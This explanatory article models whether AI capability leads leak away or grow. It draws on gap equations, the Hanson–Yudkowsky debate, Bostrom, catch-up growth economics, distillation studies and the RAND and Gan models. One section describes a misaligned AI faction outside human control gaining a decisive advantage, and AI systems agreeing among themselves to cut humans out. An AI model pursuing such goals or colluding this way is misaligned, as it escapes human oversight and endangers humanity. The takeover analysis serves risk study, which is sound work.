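# Knowledge leakage and the growth of AI leads

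## What does it mean for an AI lead to leak away?

The AI developer with the most capable systems can use them for research and so extend its lead. This leader may be a firm, a country or even an AI system acting on its own behalf. A follower can avoid rediscovering everything by reading what the leader publishes, hiring its staff, studying its products or breaking into its computers. Economists call it a spillover when one actor uses another's knowledge without paying its full cost, and a leak is a spillover that the leader did not want.

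A lead leaks away when knowledge reaches the follower faster than the leader's better AI produces more. The leader keeps what it knew, but its advantage over the follower shrinks. Whether leads leak away matters most to people who expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, because a head start of a few months might then turn into lasting power over everyone else.

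### A simple law for the gap

Let G stand for the capability gap, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two actors' capabilities. Logarithms turn ratios into differences: at a gap of 1 the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as capable as the follower's, on whatever scale one uses, and at a gap of 5 it is about 150 times as capable. The simplest law for how the gap moves is

dG/dt = d + (r − δ)G

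- dG/dt is the speed at which the gap changes, per year.
- d is the leader's constant speed advantage, the part of its extra pace that does not depend on the gap. More chips or better researchers would raise it. Stronger research by the follower itself lowers it, and can make it negative.
- r is the feedback rate: how strongly a larger gap speeds up the leader's progress relative to the follower's.
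- δ is the leakage rate: the share of the gap that knowledge from the leader closes each year, whether or not the leader allows the flow.

The law follows from three assumptions. Each actor's research speed depends on how good its own AI is, and over a modest range an actor one unit ahead moves r units a year faster. The leader also has a fixed speed advantage d. The follower gains δG a year from what the leader already knows. Subtracting the follower's speed from the leader's gives the equation.

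Everything then turns on whether δ is larger than r. If it is, the gap settles at d/(δ − r), and a gap that starts out wider than that shrinks towards it. If r is larger, the gap grows without limit, and at an increasing pace. Take d = 1 and r = 0.3 a year, and start the two rivals level:

| Leakage rate δ | Gap after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
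| 0.5 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 4.9 | settles at 5 |
| 0.4 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 8.6 | settles at 10 |
| 0.3 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | grows steadily |
| 0.2 | 6.5 | 17.2 | 63.9 | grows ever faster |

These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Near the threshold, a small change in leakage makes a large difference. Cutting δ from 0.5 to 0.4, for example, doubles the resting gap. After one year, however, the gap is about 0.9 with δ at 0.5 and about 1.05 with δ at 0.2, so an observer who sees a lead widening in the early years cannot tell from that alone whether it will ever stop.

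The size of the head start matters most when d is negative, as it would be for a small but advanced leader facing a much larger follower. If r also exceeds δ, the lead grows if it starts above a certain threshold and disappears if it starts below it. With d = −1 and r − δ = 0.1, the threshold is 10.

Sytsma (2026) uses an equation of the same form in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report that models competition between two economic blocs. The equation gives the leader a temporary constant advantage and multiplies the existing technology gap by a single coefficient, which represents self-reinforcement net of diffusion and corresponds to r − δ. For example, a coefficient of −0.14 would close half the gap in about five years if nothing else affected it. The RAND model adds a term for what the leader learns by deploying its AI widely. Sytsma also notes that if catch-up grew stronger as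 the gap widened, the result could be a very large but finite lead instead of runaway growth.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) finds, in a back-of-the-envelope calculation from existing data, that the feedback loops in AI development are not yet strong enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening. If research speed depends on AI capability in the way the simple law assumes, loops that weak would put r at or below zero today, and any steady leakage, however small, would keep the gap finite. This inference is rough, because the calculation concerns AI progress as a whole and not a race between two developers. Even if r is below δ now, it could exceed δ later in the same race.

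The other rate, δ, combines leakage through published papers, departing employees, spying, distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and theft of weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). Some of these barely resemble a rate. A stolen set of weights may close most of the gap overnight, and then nothing more arrives until the next theft. All of them also depend on the follower's absorptive capacity, the skill and equipment it needs to use what it obtains. δ is a long-run average over all this, so two races with the same δ could look quite different from month to month.

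### Three measures of a lead

People who say that one developer is "a year ahead" may mean several things. Suppose the leader is at 12 on a logarithmic scale of capability and the follower is at 8, so the capability gap is 4. If the leader has been advancing by 4 units a year, it was at the follower's present level one year ago, so the calendar lag is one year. Now suppose the leader stops advancing, the follower's own research adds 1 unit a year, and leakage closes the remaining gap at a continuous rate of 50% a year. The catch-up time is then about 2.2 years, compared with four years without leakage.

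The measures can move in opposite directions. A leader that advances by 8 units a year and stands 6 units ahead has a wider capability gap than before, but its calendar lag is only nine months. Calendar lag is the easiest of the three to observe, because release dates and test scores are enough to calculate it. But a leader deciding whether it can safely pause for safety work needs to know its catch-up time, and the capability gap is the relevant measure for anyone worried about domination.

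### Where the question came from

The dispute over whether AI leads would leak away took shape on a blog in late 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, disagreed about whether one AI project could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts.

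Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which uses its tools to improve those same tools. It keeps the main results for internal use instead of selling them, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson's best candidate for a real group that came close to this was Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Despite Engelbart's long head start in tools for making tools, the team displaced nobody and lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

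A few days later Hanson listed the factors that make a winner's margin large or small. Information leaks narrow it because rivals copy whoever is doing best, and shared standards narrow it further by making the leaked information easier to use. Farming and industry had produced less lopsided outcomes than some earlier transitions, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more easily than before. Yudkowsky accepted every factor but disagreed about how much each one mattered. He gave most weight to cumulative advantage and to how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work.

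On 3 December Yudkowsky argued that leaks would do little to help rival AIs. Two AI systems with different designs store what they learn in different internal forms, so an improvement to one does not fit into the other. Developers at the time rarely bought ready-made learned content for a new system and instead trained it from scratch on raw examples. Yudkowsky accepted that copies of one design might share what they learned, and that a few general algorithms would work across designs. But he argued that an AI able to understand and adapt improvements from an unfamiliar system could already do AI research, and that the explosive phase would have begun by then. He concluded that the gains from self-improvement, and the further gains that build on them, were "likely to stay local".

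Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many different forms and then settle on common standards, after which developers who keep to odd designs fall behind. Hanson expected an AI's knowledge to matter more than its architecture, and thought a community could pool knowledge. One project would need many deep insights in quick succession to get far ahead by architecture alone. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it only about a millionfold, which Hanson thought was nowhere near enough. On 7 December, Hanson wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality".

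In the gap law's terms, Hanson expected a high δ, and Yudkowsky expected a low δ with a very high r. Yudkowsky would not have welcomed this translation, because he wrote that no mathematics could predict the course of a fast takeoff, in which sudden jumps and bottlenecks would outweigh any smooth curve. That is a fair objection to using the law for forecasts, but a weaker objection to using it to locate the disagreement, which is about how much of one project's progress others can use. That still depends partly on whether different AI designs can use each other's improvements.

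*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises, for an online reading group, the chapter on leads from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom calls a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world a decisive strategic advantage. Whether anyone gains one depends partly on how fast AI takes off and partly on how fast the leader's ideas spread. In past technology races between great powers, the nearest rival was typically a few months to a few years behind.

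Bostrom held that imitation works against the leader, but doubted that this effect must strengthen as the gap grows. A follower that drops too far back may no longer understand what the leader is doing, or may lack the machinery to use it. In the gap law, δ would then fall when the gap is large. An AI leader might also leak less than a human organisation, because its parts need not have loyalties of their own and it has no disgruntled staff for a rival to bribe.

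Calendar lag can mislead because the capability gap between two projects can become enormous while the lag stays the same. In one of Bostrom's examples, two projects are six months apart. Each needs nine months to go from human level to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches strong superintelligence three months before the follower reaches the self-improvement stage.

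Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the opposing case in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or in wartime through a country or coalition. A small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its technical edge makes up for its size. It usually sells or leases its technology, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. One reader objected that a project might need to outmatch only the world's armies. Christiano answered that a thousandfold gain would still leave the project smaller than those armies. His argument describes the case where d is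 negative and a lead below the tipping point dies away. It is weaker when the leader is already a superpower or one of a handful of giant firms.

The expectation of shared growth remained common enough for AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* to start from it, and writers on AI strategy still disagree about it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI systems do the research, their ability alone sets the pace, so any gap can only grow. But although automated research raises r, the gap still closes if enough of the results leak. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses this point to argue that current cybersecurity cannot stop a state from stealing a leading model, so a huge lead is unlikely, provided the thief has the skill to use the model and improve it further.

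### When the leader is a misaligned AI

The leader could be a misaligned AI faction outside human control. Such a faction is one or more AI systems, often copies of one model, that pursue shared goals their developers did not intend. If it got far enough ahead, nobody could stop it, and humanity's future would depend on its goals. Rivals that kept up, whether AI systems loyal to people or other factions with different goals, could resist it or bargain with it, so how fast its discoveries reach them matters to humans.

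Rivalry among AIs may not be enough to protect people, however. Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs will not race ahead of one another than that AIs as a group will not race ahead of humans. He expected AIs without humane values to agree readily on cutting humans out. Hanson answered that AIs would rely on institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would hesitate to wreck those institutions by turning on humans. Even if those institutions protected humans, they would not help humans catch up. A human brain cannot install an AI's improvements to its own code, and Yudkowsky called the barrier to sharing them with biological humans "essentially absolute". Leakage could therefore keep AI factions level with one another while humans fell further behind.

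## When does copying keep a follower within reach?

In the simple gap law, leakage closes the same share of the gap every year, however wide the gap is. Economists who study why some poor countries catch up with rich ones and others never do have tried several other assumptions. The choice of assumption matters because two followers that copy equally well when they are just behind the leader can have very different outcomes once they are far behind.

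### A pull that grows with the gap

In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) presented one of the oldest of these models. They started from the observation that better educated American farmers adopted productive innovations earlier, and thought this was because those farmers better understood the information they got from the government, farm journals and seed companies. In their model, the frontier is the technology everyone would use if knowledge spread instantly, and it advances at a constant rate. Each year the technology in use closes a fraction of its gap with the frontier, and that fraction rises with education. More education therefore narrows the gap but does not change long-run growth, because the technology in use ends up advancing exactly as fast as the frontier.

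Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, put a leading country in place of the abstract frontier and let the follower make some progress of its own. Let R be the leader's technology divided by the follower's, so that R is 1 when they are level. (R has nothing to do with the feedback rate r. Its natural logarithm is the capability gap G.) Then

follower's growth rate = g_F + c(R − 1)

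where g_F is growth from the follower's own research and c measures how well it copies. The leader grows at g_L and copies from nobody, so R grows at the rate g_L − g_F − c(R − 1). It stops growing when

R = 1 + (g_L − g_F)/c

If the leader grows at 40% a year, the follower's own research yields 10%, and c = 0.2, then R settles at 1 + 0.3/0.2 = 2.5. At that point, copying adds 30 percentage points to the follower's growth, so both actors grow at 40%. A follower that copies less effectively settles further behind. With c = 0.02, for example, R settles at 16. The follower keeps falling further behind only if c = 0, meaning it learns nothing from the leader.

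That guarantee rests on the strong assumption that a follower gains more from copying the further it falls behind. With c = 0.2, a follower ten times behind would gain 180 percentage points of growth a year from copying, and one a hundred times behind would gain almost 2,000. The second follower would have to absorb all that with the staff and equipment of an actor that far behind.

### A pull with a ceiling

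Benhabib and Spiegel compare this with the logistic form, which looks almost the same:

follower's growth rate = g_F + c(1 − 1/R)

When R is 1.1 and c is 0.2, copying adds 2 percentage points under the Nelson–Phelps form and 1.8 under this one. But 1 − 1/R is always less than 1, so under this form copying always adds less than c, however large R is.

R stops growing only if copying makes up the whole difference between the two actors' own growth rates, which happens when c(1 − 1/R) = g_L − g_F. The left side is always below c, so c must be greater than g_L − g_F. In that case R settles at c/(c − (g_L − g_F)). If c is smaller, R grows without limit, at a rate that falls towards g_L − g_F − c.

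In the running example the difference is 0.3. With c = 0.2 the follower therefore loses touch, and with c = 0.5 it stays within reach. Starting level, R develops like this:

| Form and copying ability | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nelson–Phelps, c = 0.2 | 1.31 | 2.23 | 2.47 | 2.50 | settles at 2.5 |
| Logistic, c = 0.2 | 1.32 | 2.95 | 6.15 | 20.2 | grows at a rate approaching 10% a year |
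| Logistic, c = 0.5 | 1.27 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.47 | settles at 2.5 |

The follower that falls further behind every year still benefits greatly from copying. Its growth approaches 30% a year, three times what it would manage alone.

According to Benhabib and Spiegel, whether the pull has a ceiling depends on the cost of copying. If copying keeps getting cheaper the further back a follower is, because more easy things remain to be copied, the follower's budget buys more progress as it falls behind, and the lead always settles at a stable size. If even the easiest innovation has some minimum cost to adopt, a given budget buys only so much progress a year, and a leader that moves faster than that keeps pulling further ahead.

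They also place both forms in one family, with a pull of (c/s)(1 − R^−s). Setting s to −1 gives the Nelson–Phelps form, and setting it to 1 gives the logistic. As s approaches 0, the pull becomes c times the logarithm of R, which is the leakage term of the simple gap law with c in place of δ. The simple law therefore lies between the two forms. Without feedback, its gap always settles, as in the Nelson–Phelps form, but at a larger R, about 4.5 in the example with c = 0.2. Any s above zero caps the pull.

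A ceiling on copying becomes more dangerous when the leader's progress speeds up its further progress. Suppose that, in the logistic form with c = 0.5, each unit of G adds 5 percentage points a year to the difference between the leader's own growth and the follower's. A modest lead still settles at about 3.7 times. But if the leader gets more than about 43 times ahead, its lead keeps growing indefinitely, because the feedback continues to strengthen after copying has nearly reached its limit. This can't happen under the Nelson–Phelps form, where the pull from copying eventually outgrows the feedback. A one-off jump, such as a breakthrough the leader keeps secret for a while, could therefore have permanent effects under the logistic form but only temporary effects under the Nelson–Phelps form.

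### What makes a good copier

Whether a follower stays within reach therefore depends heavily on c. For countries, Benhabib and Spiegel assume that schooling determines c. For firms, the standard account is Cohen and Levinthal's *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), which defines absorptive capacity as the ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it commercially. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows. In one of their examples, students who had already learned the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did.

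Firms acquire much of this knowledge as a by-product of their own research and manufacturing. Research leads to new discoveries and also helps a firm understand other people's, so g_F and c are not independent. A follower that runs down its own laboratory because it expects copying to be cheaper will eventually get worse at copying too.

A firm that lacks the capacity to use outside knowledge can buy it only slowly. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can simply hire or acquire this capacity, because much of it is specific to the firm and people learn it only by working there. New technical staff take considerable time to become useful. In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing can suffer what they call lockout. It no longer recognises which developments matter, so it sees no reason to start investing again, and starting again becomes more expensive in the meantime. In the equations,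 c would then fall as R rises, which is worse for the follower than the logistic form, where c is constant.

### The test on 84 countries

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the forms on 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, with the United States as the leader. They measured technology by total factor productivity, the part of a country's output that its capital and labour do not account for. They used average years of schooling among people over 25 as a proxy for both the ability to innovate and the ability to copy.

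An earlier draft, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), reports the estimates of s. With schooling measured in 1960, s was 2.3 or 3.2, depending on whether the equation included a constant. With average schooling over the period, it was about 1.2 either way. All four estimates are more than two standard errors above −1, so the pure Nelson–Phelps form fits these countries badly. The two higher estimates are significantly above zero only at the 10% level, and the two lower ones are not significantly above zero even at that level. This weakens the case for permanent divergence, which requires s to be above zero.

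The authors favour the logistic form and use it to calculate that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to gain on the United States. Other versions of their equation give thresholds from about 1.3 to 2.8 years. Twenty-seven countries fell short of 1.78 years, and 22 of them had slower productivity growth than the United States over the next 35 years.

This result is less striking than the draft's text makes it seem. The text puts the number of countries that outgrew the United States at 49 out of 84, but the growth rates in the draft's own country table put it at only 32. By that table, about half of the followers above the threshold (29 of 56) also fell further behind, compared with about four-fifths of those below it. The difference is still sizeable, but the threshold came from the same data that it appears to predict, and Benhabib and Spiegel say that the comparison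 is not a formal test.

By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years of schooling, because Americans were also spending longer in school, but only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it. Most of the countries that the model predicted in 1960 would keep falling behind had since invested enough in schooling to pass the threshold. Divergence in the logistic form is therefore permanent only if the follower's abilities don't change.

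### When the follower gets everything late

Nelson and Phelps also sketched a simpler model, in which the technology in use lags the frontier by a fixed number of years. They thought it unrealistic, partly because the delay did not depend on how profitable the unused techniques had become. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, revives the idea to ask what happens to poorer countries if AI accelerates growth in rich ones. The paper covers income and the use of AI in production, not the ability to build AI.

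In the model, the delay comes from the cost of machines relative to labour. A firm automates a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker, and machine costs fall steadily everywhere. Automation comes later where wages are low, credit is expensive or the electricity is unreliable. If machine costs halve every three years and a poor country's machine-to-labour cost ratio is ten times higher than the frontier's, it automates each task about ten years later.

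Latham-Proença then compares two versions of the same developing economy, one that receives AI's boost to growth at once and one that receives it ten years late. In both, the boost builds up over 15 years to 16 percentage points a year, so the early version has the full boost from year 15 and the late version from year 25. The early version grows faster until year 25, which widens the gap between them. After that, both grow at the same rate and the gap stops widening.

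The gap in log income always equals the total boost that the prompt version has received over the last ten years. Once the boost is steady, the gap is B × D, where B is the size of the boost and D is the delay. The ratio of incomes is therefore e^(BD). With a boost of 0.16 and a delay of ten years, that is e^1.6, or 4.95. In the model, the gap never closes. It would close if the boost faded at the frontier first, and it would keep widening if frontier growth kept accelerating.

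The ten-year delay is Latham-Proença's judgement, drawing on historical estimates by the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri. Their estimates imply that the internet and personal computers reached slow-adopting countries about six years after fast-adopting ones, and mobile phones about eight years after. Latham-Proença adds a few years because poorer countries also use new technologies less intensively once they have them. But if those countries never used AI as intensively as frontier countries do, a delay alone would not describe their position, because their boost would be smaller as well as later.

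The three models respond differently when the leader speeds up. Suppose the leader in the earlier example doubles its growth to 80% a year while the follower's own research and copying ability stay the same. Under the Nelson–Phelps form with c = 0.2, R rises from 2.5 to 4.5 and settles again. With a fixed delay of about 2.3 years, R also starts at 2.5 but rises to 6.25. Under the logistic form with c = 0.5, the difference in own growth rates is now 0.7, well above the ceiling, so a follower that had been keeping up falls behind without limit.

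### Which form suits AI?

A ceiling seems more plausible for a follower that has to learn the leader's methods and apply them itself. Besides understanding, such a follower needs computing power, without which some of the best ideas are worth much less. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They retrained small models with individual innovations removed and found that the innovations together accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

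Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the benefit of that switch grew with scale. The transformer needed about 8 times less computing power than the older design to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023 gives a saving of about 350-fold, though this is a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in these scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. A developer with a small budget could read the same papers as everyone else and get only a fraction of the benefit. However, a shortage of computing power lowers c at any distance from the leader, so it gives the pull its logistic shape only if the followers furthest behind also have the least computing power, which is likely but not certain.

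Distillation provides a more direct test, because a follower can train on the outputs of stronger or weaker models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) confirms that a larger teacher does not always produce a better student. According to *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026), a student of fixed size with a fixed amount of training data improves at first as its teacher gets better, then gets worse, though more training changes which teacher is best. Taken literally, this would mean that copying helps a follower less the further behind it is, as Bostrom suspected. But if the leader's best model is too advanced to learn from, the follower may still be able to learn from an older or smaller one.

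The problem may also be less serious than it looked. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, repeated earlier experiments on mathematics and found that distillation had usually made the students worse, so those experiments had mostly compared how much harm different teachers did. They then used reasoning tasks on which students had more to learn, and trained the students on every example their teacher solved correctly. A harmful capacity gap appeared in eight of the eleven tasks where distillation worked when the teachers differed in size, but in only two of ten when they differed in how long they reasoned. Where one teacher was much stronger than the other, its students did as well or better, mainly because it supplied more correct examples, not because the reasoning in each one was better. These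 were mostly single runs on small test sets, but they are evidence against the idea that copying helps a follower much less when the leader is far ahead.

None of the three models fits stolen weights well, because the weights arrive all at once. The Nelson–Phelps form is closer than the logistic, though, because a thief with enough computing power to run the weights gains more the further behind it was.

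The answer also depends on what R measures. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026) compares a developer whose spending on training grows exponentially with one whose spending stays flat, while both benefit from the same improvements in algorithms and hardware. The paper proves that on any score with an upper limit, such as the percentage of tasks solved, the difference between the two eventually vanishes. On scores without a limit, it usually persists or grows. Suppose the leader fails one task in 1,000 and the follower one in 100, and that some years later they fail one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The difference in success rates has shrunk from 0.9 percentage points to about 0.1, while the ratio of failure rates has grown from 10 to 100. Someone who checks the AI's work after every short task will care about the difference in success rates, while someone who wants it to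 work unsupervised for weeks will care about the ratio of failure rates.

Even with an agreed measure, it would be very hard in practice to tell from a close race which form is right. With c = 0.2 and the leader 1.3 times ahead, copying adds 6 percentage points a year to the follower's growth under the Nelson–Phelps form and 4.6 under the logistic. With the leader ten times ahead, the figures are 180 and 18. The countries in Benhabib and Spiegel's sample were spread widely enough to distinguish the two forms, but only just. AI developers that stay close behind the leader are not spread that widely, so their success in keeping up is weak evidence about what would happen to a follower that had already fallen far behind.

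## What do models of AI competition find?

In 2026, two economists each published a model that puts numbers into equations like these. Sytsma's RAND model simulates two economic blocs over 20 years, and the leader's advantage keeps growing in about four out of five runs. Gan's model, in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long a country that pauses AI development could stay ahead of one that continues, and in the simplest version no lead can grow for ever. Much of the difference comes from the values the two economists chose for leakage and self-reinforcement, which neither could estimate from data on AI.

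### How a lead can grow while technology spreads

Sytsma tracks a technology gap x, meaning how much better the leader's AI is, and a deployment gap z, meaning how much more widely its economy uses AI. Both are in logarithms. Once any initial advantage has worn off, and as long as neither bloc is short of hardware, the gaps follow

dx/dt = λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λz·z

- λx is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth, the r − δ of the simple gap law.
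- β is how much the leader's technology gains from wider use, for example through the data that use produces.
- ρ is how much better technology speeds up deployment.
- λz plays the same part for deployment as λx does for technology. It is negative in every simulation, because latecomers adopt AI too.

Only the difference between r and δ enters the model, so a leader that improves itself slowly and leaks very little looks the same as one that improves itself fast and leaks almost as fast. A λx of 0.1 could mean that r is 0.2 and δ is 0.1, or that r is 1.4 and δ is 1.3. Which case holds would matter to anyone trying to change the leakage rate, since halving δ would raise λx to 0.15 in the first case and to 0.75 in the second.

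Deployment can make the technology gap grow even when λx is −0.14, which by itself would halve the gap in about five years. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2. A technology gap of x can then sustain a deployment gap of ρx/0.2, and a deployment gap of z can sustain a technology gap of βz/0.2. Each round of this loop multiplies the technology gap by βρ/0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the factor is a quarter and both gaps shrink towards zero. If they are both 0.4, the factor is four and both gaps grow, eventually doubling every three and a half years, although diffusion alone would halve the technology gap in that time.

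In general, a lead grows in this way when βρ > λxλz. Sytsma calls the loop a development flywheel. Under this condition, a follower can learn from the leader at a steady rate and still fall further behind, because the leader's wider use of AI adds to the gap faster than learning closes it. A leader can therefore pull away by using AI more widely as well as by cutting leakage, and a follower that steals secrets efficiently may still lose if it is slow to use AI.

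In practice, a shortage of hardware soon limits the flywheel. Once deployment outgrows the available chips and data centres, the leader can keep extending its lead only if its extra income buys hardware fast enough. The new hardware allows more deployment, which improves the leader's technology. The RAND report's "stable gap" example easily meets the flywheel condition, with βρ at 0.08 and λxλz at 0.0225, but its gap stays bounded only because hardware is scarce.

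### What the simulations show

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing most of the parameters uniformly at random from set ranges. The leader started with a temporary advantage in technology, deployment and hardware that lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to it either quickly or slowly. A two-year advantage could put the leader up to about seven times ahead in any one of these areas. The main measure of a decisive lead was a hundredfold income gap within 20 years.

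The lead faded in 20–24% of runs and reached a hundredfold in 39–62%, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed the share of leads that faded. With fast investment, for example, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of hundredfold gaps from 46% to 62%, while the share of fading leads stayed between 20% and 22%. As in the simple law once d has worn off, whether the gap grows depends on the parameters, and a longer head start makes it large sooner.

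Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had λx above zero. The report labels these runs "intelligence explosion present", but the label also covers some slow processes. For example, when λx is 0.05, a technology gap takes 14 years to double by itself. In the other 82 runs, diffusion was stronger than self-reinforcement. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of them, and the development flywheel drove two. Sytsma's summary gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years when λx is positive and about 14.5 years when it is not.

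The range for λx runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of it lies above zero. Because λz is always negative, any positive λx meets the condition for divergence whatever values β and ρ take, as a footnote in the report acknowledges. More than three-fifths of the runs were therefore certain to diverge before the simulation began. Assuming that the random draws spread evenly over the range, the published totals imply roughly the following split:

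| Outcome after 20 years | λx below zero (about 1,500 runs) | λx above zero (about 2,500 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead fades | 56% | 0% |
| Lead grows, but income gap stays below a hundredfold | 38% | 22% |
| Income gap reaches a hundredfold | 5% | 78% |

About half of all runs reach a hundredfold gap, but this figure averages two very different columns, and the choice of range determined each column's weight. For someone confident that diffusion will outpace self-reinforcement, the left-hand column is the relevant one, and extreme gaps are rare there. The 38% in that column is also less alarming than it sounds, because across all the runs in which the lead grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader's income was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's after 20 years.

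The flywheel does not need unusual conditions, though. In the simulations, λxλz can never exceed 0.108 when λx is negative, so the condition is met even if β and ρ, which can each range from 0 to 1, are both only one-third. Pure flywheel cases are so rare because hardware is scarce. Sytsma says that there is no empirical precedent for β or ρ, so the 5% is no better established than the 78%.

### Where the range comes from

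The lower end of the range for λx is based on studies of how quickly companies' past research loses value, which typically find a rate of 15% a year. The report allows for up to twice that rate. But a company's research can lose value because someone invents something better, even if no rival has learned what the company found, so these studies are only loosely related to leakage.

Sytsma has no precedent for the upper end and calculates it from four numbers. Better software currently has about the same effect as doubling AI developers' computing power every six months, which is 1.4 logarithmic units a year. Automating AI research might make software progress four times as fast, which would add 4.2 units a year. Sytsma counts half of that addition towards the technology gap, and a quarter of that half remains as a lasting gap after diffusion and imitation. The result is 0.53, which the report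 rounds down to 0.5.

The upper limit therefore already depends on an assumption about leakage, namely that a quarter of the speed-up survives diffusion. If a tenth survived instead, the limit would be 0.21, and only about 41% of the range would be above zero. The report calls the one-quarter share a simplifying assumption and has no direct evidence for it.

The way the RAND model uses the result is also a problem. The calculation shows that the technology gap would grow by an extra 0.53 units a year if only the leader had automated its research. In the simple gap law, that is a contribution to d, the constant advantage. The RAND model instead multiplies it by the gap, which gives the same answer only when the gap is exactly 1. At a gap of 5, the leader would gain 2.5 units a year. If the 0.53 were a constant advantage, diffusion kept λx at −0.14 and deployment added nothing, the technology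 gap would settle at about 3.8, with the leader some 44 times ahead, rather than grow without limit. Treating the speed-up as feedback would require evidence that it keeps increasing as the leader gets further ahead.

Sytsma mentions in another footnote that the lead would be finite if catch-up strengthened as the gap widened. That lead could still be very large. Suppose λx starts at 0.3 and falls by 0.05 for each unit of the gap. Leaving deployment aside, the gap then stops growing at 6, when the leader is about 400 times ahead. A ceiling on copying would have the opposite effect.

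Sytsma also tested whether a follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader's income was five times its own. The strongest package, which hinders the leader's research, hardware and deployment, succeeded in 93% of the cases with λx below zero but in only 12% of the others. This is only weak evidence that a follower can do little against an intelligence explosion, because the package lowers λx by just 0.06, so it cannot make λx negative if λx starts above that. Also, neither package tested has the follower learning more from the leader, though a large enough rise in leakage would make λx negative from any starting point.

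### How long it takes to catch a leader that stops

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates the two forces that the RAND model combines. In the simplest version, the follower's speed is

a + δG

where a is its own research, G is the capability gap and δ is the leakage rate, here per month. If the leader moves at a constant speed ν, the gap changes at the rate ν − a − δG. This is the simple gap law with d = ν − a and no feedback, so the gap settles at

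G* = (ν − a)/δ

If the leader's speed is below a, this resting gap is negative, which means that the follower eventually overtakes.

Now suppose the leader stops at a gap of G₀. The gap then shrinks at the rate a + δG, which is δ times (G + a/δ). So the quantity G + a/δ shrinks by the same share each month. It starts at G₀ + a/δ and has fallen to a/δ when the follower draws level. The time this takes is

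T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

and u compares what the follower was getting from the leader with what it was achieving by itself at the moment the leader stopped. This formula gives the catch-up time of 2.2 years in the opening section's example.

Leakage shrinks as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. A follower that is six months behind and keeping pace, with u at 3.9 and δ at 13.3% a month, closes about 16% of the original gap in the first month after the leader stops. In the twelfth month it closes less than 4%, nearly all of it through its own research. It needs 12 months to cover the ground that the leader covered in six.

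A leader that slows down instead of stopping may keep its lead indefinitely but still lose much of its safety margin. If the leader in this example halves its speed, the gap shrinks and levels off at 37% of its original size. The time the follower would need to catch up if the leader then stopped falls from 12 months to just under seven.

Of two followers that are equally far behind and moving equally fast, the one that relies more on leakage is therefore less of a threat to a leader considering a pause, because it would take longer to catch up. In a fuller version of the model, Gan keeps the follower's six-month lag and initial speed fixed but varies how much of its progress comes from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in 12 months when leakage supplies 81% of its progress, 7.6 months when it supplies 41%, and six months when it supplies none.

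### Six months behind, twelve to catch up

In the fuller version, research speeds up as computing power grows and as AI gets better at research. An index measures capability from 0, where AI automates the coding side of AI research, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The same computing power produces research ten times as fast at 1 as at 0. A leader at full speed goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months.

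Gan found the leakage rate by choosing the values that would put the follower six months behind at the start and give it a 12-month catch-up time. With those values, leakage closes 10.6% of the gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Both figures follow from the two targets and the model's other assumptions rather than from measurement.

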